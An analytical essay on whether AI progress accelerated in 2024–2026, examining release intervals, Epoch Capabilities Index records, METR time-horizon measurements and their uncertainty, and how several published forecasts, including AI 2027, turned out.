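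These intervals don't measure how long OpenAI took to develop o3. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and later reports described it as a forerunner of o1. If so, OpenAI had early results at least ten months before it released o1-preview. It probably also began work on o3 before the public had seen o1.

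Overlapping projects make releases frequent even when each one is slow. Suppose a company always has four models in development, each of which takes a year. If it spaces them evenly, then

average interval = development time / number of models in development

and it releases a model every three months. With eight models in development it would release one every six weeks, although each would still take a year.

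Counting from one announcement to the next is fair if the company holds back each model for about the same time. Otherwise

time between models = time between announcements + delay before the first − delay before the second

OpenAI had already made o1-preview cheap enough to offer to the public when it announced the model, and it released a smaller version, o1-mini, the same day. When it announced o3 in December, that model was still very expensive to run and four months away from release, so OpenAI probably announced it at a much earlier stage of development. If o1-preview had been ready for five months when it was announced and o3 for only one, the models became ready about seven months apart.

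Those two delays are hypothetical, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. OpenAI may also have had a better model than o3 by December, just as it presumably had a better one than o1-preview in September. If so, comparing the announcements is fairer than it looks. But the evidence that o1 existed well before its announcement is stronger than any evidence that o3 did.

### The o3 of December and the o3 of April

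The model that OpenAI released in April differed from the one it had shown in December. ARC Prize and Epoch AI tested the public version on the benchmarks where the earlier version's results had been most surprising.

| Benchmark | o3 as announced in December 2024 | o3 as released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 75.7% (low compute), 87.5% (high compute) | 41% (low), 53% (medium) |
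| FrontierMath | 25.2%, by OpenAI's own test | about 10%, by Epoch AI's test |

Settings with the same name are not equivalent across the two versions of o3. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the version tested in December, that all its settings used less compute, and that it had not been trained on ARC-AGI puzzles. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more inference compute or better software around the model. The two FrontierMath tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in December and 290 in April.

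The lower scores therefore don't show that o3 got worse. They fit Ord's objection that the December puzzle scores depended on costly answers and on training for the benchmark. The December model and the 99 days show how fast OpenAI could raise a record. Customers waited 216 days and got a smaller gain. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 at medium effort scored 21 points above o1's 32%, while the December model at high compute scored 55 points above it.

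### More releases at the same speed of research

New models came out more often partly because more companies were making them. If four companies each release a flagship model every eight months, at evenly spaced times, the public sees a new one every two months.

Epoch AI has measured how long each leading model stayed ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. No later model up to June 2026 led for more than 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Much of the impression that releases sped up comes from comparing later models with GPT-4, which had no close competitor for most of a year.

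More frequent releases can also make the public record rise faster for a while. If the best model inside the companies improves by a steady 12 points a year and there is one release a year, the best public model falls up to 12 points behind before the next release, or 6 on average. With a release every two months, the average lag is 1 point. Switching from a release every year to one every two months therefore gives the public record a one-time gain of 5 points beyond the steady improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses a related distortion, in which a busy period counts for more because it has more releases. One version of its analysis draws straight lines between successive records and uses daily values, which did not change the main conclusions.

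Companies can also sell several versions of one model. Three of the seven models that set ECI records in 2025 were "Pro" versions, which use more inference compute than the standard ones. OpenAI released o3-pro 55 days after o3, and GPT-5 Pro 61 days after GPT-5.

Reinforcement learning also shortens the gaps by letting a developer train a new model from an old base model. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which it built from V3, 25 days later. V3's pre-training had taken 55 days, while DeepSeek's disclosed cost for R1 implies about 12 days of training on its 512 chips. R1 scored 139.7 on the index against 133.0 for V3, so DeepSeek gained 6.7 points without another round of pre-training.

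That would be acceleration if a company could repeat it, because a shorter training cycle speeds up progress when each cycle still delivers as much as the longer one did. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1, which Epoch AI assumes used the same pre-training run. The update came 128 days after the original R1 and scored 2.3 points higher. Two steps by one company are little evidence about the field, but they show why counting releases is a poor measure of progress unless the size of each gain is also considered.

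Competition can also change release dates. A week after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already given the end of January as its target when it announced o3, so it is unclear how much R1 changed the schedule.

Companies can also release models sooner by testing less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people testing OpenAI's newest models for dangerous abilities had only days for work that had once taken months. Suppose a company cuts testing from three months to one. Its next model and every model after it come out two months earlier than planned, so only the first interval between releases shrinks. To shorten later intervals too, the company would have to cut testing again each time, and it would soon have none left to cut.

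### How much each new record added

The pace of progress is the number of new records in a year multiplied by the average gain from each. Shorter gaps raise it only if the gains don't shrink by as much. Epoch AI's scores show whether the gains shrank that much in 2024 and 2025. The table lists every date on which a new model took the lead, starting from GPT-4's score of 125.8. When two record-breaking models came out on the same day, the table gives the higher score.

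| Date | Model | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.2 |
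| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 2.9 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 1.3 |

(The score for o3-pro comes from an earlier edition of the index, in which most scores differ slightly.)

In 2024 the record rose on six dates, or once every 61 days on average, for a total gain of 16.9 points. In 2025 it rose on seven dates, or once every 52 days, for a total gain of 12.0 points. Record-setting releases came slightly more often in 2025, but their average gain fell from 2.8 points to 1.7, so the year's total was smaller.

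Two models, o1-mini and o1, account for most of the difference. They contributed 12.7 of the 16.9 points in 2024, while the other four averaged about one point each. A typical record in 2025 was therefore a bigger improvement than those of early 2024, but a much smaller one than the first two records from reasoning models.

The small increase in frequency also depends on which models and gains are counted. Without the Pro versions, the record would have risen on only five dates in 2025, including 11 December, when the ordinary GPT-5.2 also took the lead. (Leaving out GPT-4 Turbo, an update of GPT-4, would make it five dates in 2024 as well.) Many of the gains are far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5's confidence interval is 147.3 to 156.3 and GPT-5 Pro's is 147.4 to 157.3, so the half-point difference between their scores may be noise. Counting only records at least three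 points above the last one counted gives three in each year.

The yearly totals depend more on which date is used for o3. Epoch AI's data include both its announcement and its release. If the announcement date is used, o3 takes the lead on 20 December 2024, and the rise would be 21.3 points for 2024 and only 7.6 for 2025. Moving one model by four months can therefore turn a moderate slowdown into a drastic one. However, using the announcement date gives the December model the score of the version OpenAI released in April 2025, which is questionable given the ARC-AGI and FrontierMath results.

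A further difficulty is whether a point means the same at 130 as at 150. Indexes of this kind assume that each test has a difficulty, b, and a steepness, a, and that a model of ability θ has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability θ equals a benchmark's difficulty b, its expected score is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^a, where a is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares this scale to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. It also argues that the design of benchmarks depends heavily on the models that exist at the time.

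So the 12.0 points of 2025 might equal the 16.9 of 2024 on another reasonable scale. The essay's objection weakens every comparison of rates on the index, including those that suggest acceleration. It matters less for the narrower finding that shorter gaps in 2025 came with smaller gains, because both quantities come from the same scale and the typical gain fell well below those of o1-mini and o1.

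### A steeper line or a single jump

This is compatible with Epoch AI's best-known result from the index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the record had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two and a half years before. Most of 2024 and all of 2025 fall in the faster period, and the two years' average rise of 14.5 points is close to the rate Epoch AI found for it.

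The analysis fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models that had set records since December 2021. Of the 5,000 breakpoint dates tested, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Two lines fit better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on the penalty used.

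The speed-up is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Some scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the slow period includes the 352 days in which nobody beat GPT-4. Epoch AI did not test the two lines against a smooth exponential curve, and it says in its description of the index's method that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

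The April breakpoint could mean that progress sped up before reasoning models existed, since its whole interval lies before the release of o1-preview, but it is also compatible with a change that began with o1. The fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If the true record jumps in September, the best such fit starts to climb some months earlier so that it can pass between the low scores before the jump and the high ones after it.

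A one-time jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year but once gains an extra 8 points overnight. From six months before the jump to 18 months after it, the index rises by 24 points, or 12 a year, which looks like a 50% acceleration. Two years later, it has risen by 40 points in four years, or 10 a year. The apparent acceleration fades as more ordinary years follow the jump, whereas a true increase in speed would last.

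The data available by the end of 2025 didn't clearly separate these possibilities, but the 2026 scores separate them much better. The next table starts from o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024 and extends it at three rates: 8.3 points a year, the rate before the break; 15.5, the rate after it; and 14, which Epoch AI later estimated from data up to September 2026.

| Date | Record holder | Actual record | At 8.3 a year | At 14 a year | At 15.5 a year |
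|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 150.9 | 156.5 | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 154.0 | 161.6 | 163.6 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 157.0 | 166.7 | 169.2 |

The data no longer fit a single large gain from reasoning followed by a gradual return to the old pace. That explanation could still be argued at the end of 2025, when the record was 3.8 points above what the old rate predicted and 1.8 below what the rate of 14 predicted. By September 2026, the old rate's prediction was 10 points too low. Starting the projection from o1-mini instead of o1 gives only 153, which is still too low.

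The estimate of 14 points a year already includes most of the 2026 scores, which makes the close match less impressive. The rate of 15.5 points a year is a fairer test because Epoch AI fitted it before 2026. Extending that rate from GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 score gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual record.

The gaps shortened again in early 2026. After GPT-5.2 Pro, the record was broken on 5 February, 5 March and 23 April, on average once every 44 days, and each new record added 2.2 points. A real speed-up would produce such frequent records and larger gains, but the record then stayed unchanged at least until late June. From December to September it rose at about 17 points a year, which made up for the slower rise of 2025 and returned it to the 14-point line. The few months of frequent releases would therefore have been a poor basis for estimating a new growth rate.

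Progress since 2024 may combine a jump with a faster trend. Epoch AI reports that reasoning models have advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When o1 reached developers in December 2024, it was 8.4 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about 17 months to reach o1's score.

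This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning on the rate of progress. Once reasoning models had taken the lead, companies had less incentive to put their best methods into non-reasoning models, which may partly explain why those models improved slowly.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fits eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judges each by how well it predicts scores not used to fit it. For example, Epoch AI might fit a curve to the data up to June 2024 and test its predictions for the following six months, then add one more record and repeat the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models.

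Several accelerating curves fit each measure about equally well, so the report gives no precise growth rate. It also can't isolate which change mattered most, because longer answers, heavier use of RL and written chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their RL training at such restricted conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up cover mostly mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

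## The risks of extending a short trend

The faster progress since 2024 is clearest in mathematics and programming, but the trend is still short. Forecasters who extend it usually start from the time horizon, a measure of programming ability published by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. A one-year forecast from that measure can vary almost fivefold depending only on the year the trend line begins.

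### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses an expert's estimate for some tasks that lack a reliable human time. The professionals have little background on each task, like new hires, so someone who knew the code would probably finish sooner.

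The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula, which METR (2026) sets out in a March review of its own methods, can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's corrected data, in which Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.9 hours at 50% success and 49 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a β of about 0.77, so the model's predicted chance of success is 77% on a one-hour task and 33% on a 12-hour one.

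These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which most forecasts rely on.

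### One model and three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and published doubling times for three periods. It put Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, at 320 minutes. (The 4.9 hours above is the same model after a later correction.) A forecast from that point is

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

| Trend line begins in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
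|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

At 40 working hours a week, the two-year forecasts range from under two weeks of work to 40 weeks. The steepest line reaches a month-long project, or 167 working hours, in February 2027, the middle one in September 2027 and the shallowest in July 2028. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the forecasts of late 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

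The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Extending the middle trend line by a year gives 20 hours from the low end and 84 hours from the high end. This range is nearly as wide as the one produced by choosing different starting years.

METR's change of tasks also altered the forecast without any new model. On the old set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which gives a horizon of 49 hours after a year. The new set gives 93 hours. It lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

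### Where the measurements run out

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Starting from the corrected 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, the three doubling times predict 6.3, 7.2 and 8.7 hours for that date. All three predictions fall inside the estimate's confidence interval, which runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so what looks like a sharp acceleration could be measurement error. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

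When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the middle line. The drop came mainly from excluding RE-Bench, five machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR considered the scores legitimate. Both figures are defensible, but they support quite different conclusions about early 2026.

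METR also found an error in its own fitting procedure. An unnecessary penalty had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it in March 2026 cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Estimates for older models changed less, so the error had made recent growth look faster than it was.

Even the corrected curve gives odd results near the limit of the test. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them can make it steeper and cause it to cross 50% at a shorter task length.

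In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already called the expanded task set nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, and warned that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. All three one-year forecasts in the table are above 16 hours, so METR could not have used this version of the test to determine which was right. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

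### How a short trend misleads

A smooth trend line can be based on very little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that the original test had only 14 tasks in that range. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that good tasks are hard to produce and that the team had made only as many as it needed for acceptable error bars.

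Such error bars make a short trend uncertain, as two models from the January table show. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes about two years later, which gives a doubling time of 116 days. If the true horizon was at the top of the interval for GPT-4 and at the bottom for Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 166 days. If the errors ran the other way, it was 85 days. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, since both models took the same tasks and a badly timed task affects both. But METR gave no interval for its trend line since 2024.

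*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) offers some reassurance. It added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. One untested possibility is that stronger programmers did the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could change the slope.

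Choosing the starting year after seeing the data causes a different problem. An analyst who notices a steep stretch and starts the trend line at its beginning will get a steep line, whether the cause is a lasting change, a one-time jump or luck. The line from 2024 begins shortly before the first reasoning models, and analysts wanted a separate line because those models brought large early gains.

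Those early gains may also have been easier than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1 reached 40 minutes by December, an eightfold gain in seven months. The next sevenfold gain, to Opus 4.5, took more than eleven months. A forecaster who extends the line from 2024 assumes that later gains will come about as easily as those made where difficulty barely rises.

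The same question came up in November 2026 about Anthropic. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the points quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no change in growth rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Much of the evidence for a faster rate therefore comes from three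 unreleased models.

A trend also depends on inputs, and some inputs grow at rates that nobody can sustain. Tenfold growth in RL compute every few months was one example. Spending on coding agents is a newer one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. At that monthly rate, the figure would reach nearly $800,000 a day per researcher within a year, so the growth has to slow long before then.

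Progress needn't slow at the same time if something else drives it instead. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it to the company's use of AI in research. Economists disagree about how much of the acceleration is left to explain. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. If they are right, maintaining the new pace will require spending to keep growing unusually fast.

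Benchmarks near their ceiling can understate or overstate progress. o3 had already come close to the maximum score on the AIME, so a chart of AIME scores would have flattened however much the next model improved. Time horizon estimates can instead rise sharply when a model solves nearly every task, because too few hard tasks remain to set an upper limit.

Finally, a success rate of 50% is too low for many uses. Metavert gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two values falls to about 20 seconds at 99%. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much shorter the horizon gets when failures must be rare. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken ones. An even chance of success may be enough for a company that can check the result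 quickly and try again, but it may not be enough for one that has to review hours of work by hand.

Success rates on a company's own work are lower still. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Projections that convert capability-index scores into METR horizons are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. The rest is presumably because real work is messier than a self-contained test.

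The gap in level is weaker evidence about growth. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%), so the task length they could handle at a given success rate in that range more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. But Naam finds that at 80% success, the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Researchers may also choose different tasks for better models, which would distort both comparisons.

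### The case for extending the line anyway

Forecasters who reject the trend line need another method, and expert judgement has often done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Besiroglu, whose organisation created the FrontierMath benchmark, had expected a model to score 25% on it a year later than o3 did. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

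METR's 2025 record favors extrapolation even more. Its original paper, published that March, reported a doubling every seven months since 2019. It also noted, based on about six data points, that growth might have sped up since 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. Over the next nine months, the long trend implied 2.4-fold growth and the short one between 3.5-fold and 8-fold. Actual growth was about sixfold, according to a January note that one of the paper's main authors published through METR (2026), so the short trend gave the better forecast despite the much weaker evidence for it.

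This success is a reason to take a recent change in slope seriously, but it doesn't show that the new slope will last for years. The same author wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. In Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025), published when the first results attracted wide attention, another author warned against naive extrapolation but noted that the trend, if it continued, would bring month-long projects within reach by the early 2030s. The steepest trend line now puts such projects within reach in early 2027.

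A curve that eventually flattens is also hard to extrapolate. METR rejects a logistic curve for its time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a fit to the early part alone can put the ceiling almost anywhere. The line and the sigmoid in the ScaleRL example had the same problem. An exponential is therefore a reasonable default for the next few months. A two-year forecast should span at least 70 to 1,600 hours, and uncertainty in the starting point widens that range further.

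### How the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 turned out

In December 2024, Noam Brown expected the pace from o1 to o3 to continue, and Clark predicted faster progress in 2025 than in 2024. Brown was right that rapid gains would continue. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising through 2025 and 2026 at well above the old rate.

Clark's comparison is harder to judge because he named no measure. The index rose less in 2025 than in 2024. The best time horizon grew about elevenfold in 2024, from 3.6 minutes to o1's 40, and about ninefold in 2025, to roughly six hours for GPT-5.2. By these measures, progress was fast in both years but slightly slower in 2025. However, the 2024 growth was mostly across task lengths where Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases, while the 2025 growth was on harder tasks, so Clark may well have been right if progress is measured by difficulty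 for AI.

Neither outcome shows whether the reasons given were right. The optimists attributed progress to more reinforcement learning and better base models, but companies disclose too little about either for outsiders to separate their effects. Better training problems or AI help with research would have produced the same upward trend.

In May 2025 Josh You predicted that growth in RL compute would have to slow once it caught up with total training compute, probably by 2026 if RL kept growing at the o3 pace, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. xAI's statements about Grok 4 suggest that at least one company reached that point within two months, but progress did not slow. The capabilities index kept rising at its fast pace in 2026, and Anthropic's internal index rose faster than before.

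That counts against the forecast of performance, which You had hedged, but not against the forecast of compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast RL compute grew in 2026. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, as one would expect if compute could no longer grow as fast as it had in 2024. The finding also shows that the argument is weak where it infers slower progress from slower compute growth. Progress might not slow if methods and data improved, as You had noted, and METR's explanation of the acceleration describes one way methods could improve faster.

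In the autumn of 2025, Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end after another jump or two, and AI progress to slow. A year later, the leading models had improved a great deal, so his prediction of a slowdown looks wrong so far. His prediction about RL remains untested. The progress in 2026 may have come partly from the last affordable jump he had allowed for, or additional RL may have contributed little. No company has published the curve needed to tell which, one showing the cost of the latest tenfold increase in RL compute and the improvement it produced.

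His concern about paying for longer thinking at every use has held up better. He doubted that ordinary consumers would pay a thousand dollars a day, but he made an exception for industrial uses such as programming, which clearly covers OpenAI's research. The median researcher there now uses more than $2,000 of inference a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile use $23,000. These figures are list prices for usage by OpenAI's own staff, so they show that at least one company considers some work worth that much inference, but not what an outside customer would pay.

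*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over more and more of AI research, speeding up their own improvement until they far surpass humans. By August, commenters under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) were comparing the scenario with events. One noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's accelerating trend reached four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench was 75%, while the scenario had 85% by the end of August.

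The scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and put progress on the quantitative measures at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, developments that the scenario spreads over a year would take about 18 months. Because the 80% horizon grows exponentially, a forecast that is far too high can still be only slightly early. Opus 4.5 ended the year at 49 minutes, a fifth of the predicted four hours, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than predicted.

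By November 2026, assessments of the scenario had diverged. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up in research several months ahead of the scenario, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". Naam, however, finds that the original scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

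Both assessments can be right because they cover different parts of the scenario. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic while people stayed in charge and used it mostly as an assistant. An assistant can be very useful even if it reliably finishes only short tasks by itself. The scenario's later stages, in which AI does the research without people, depend much more on the ability to finish long tasks, which Naam finds missing.

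*AI 2027* is also the only one of these forecasts whose mechanism outsiders have examined directly. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, and that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing.
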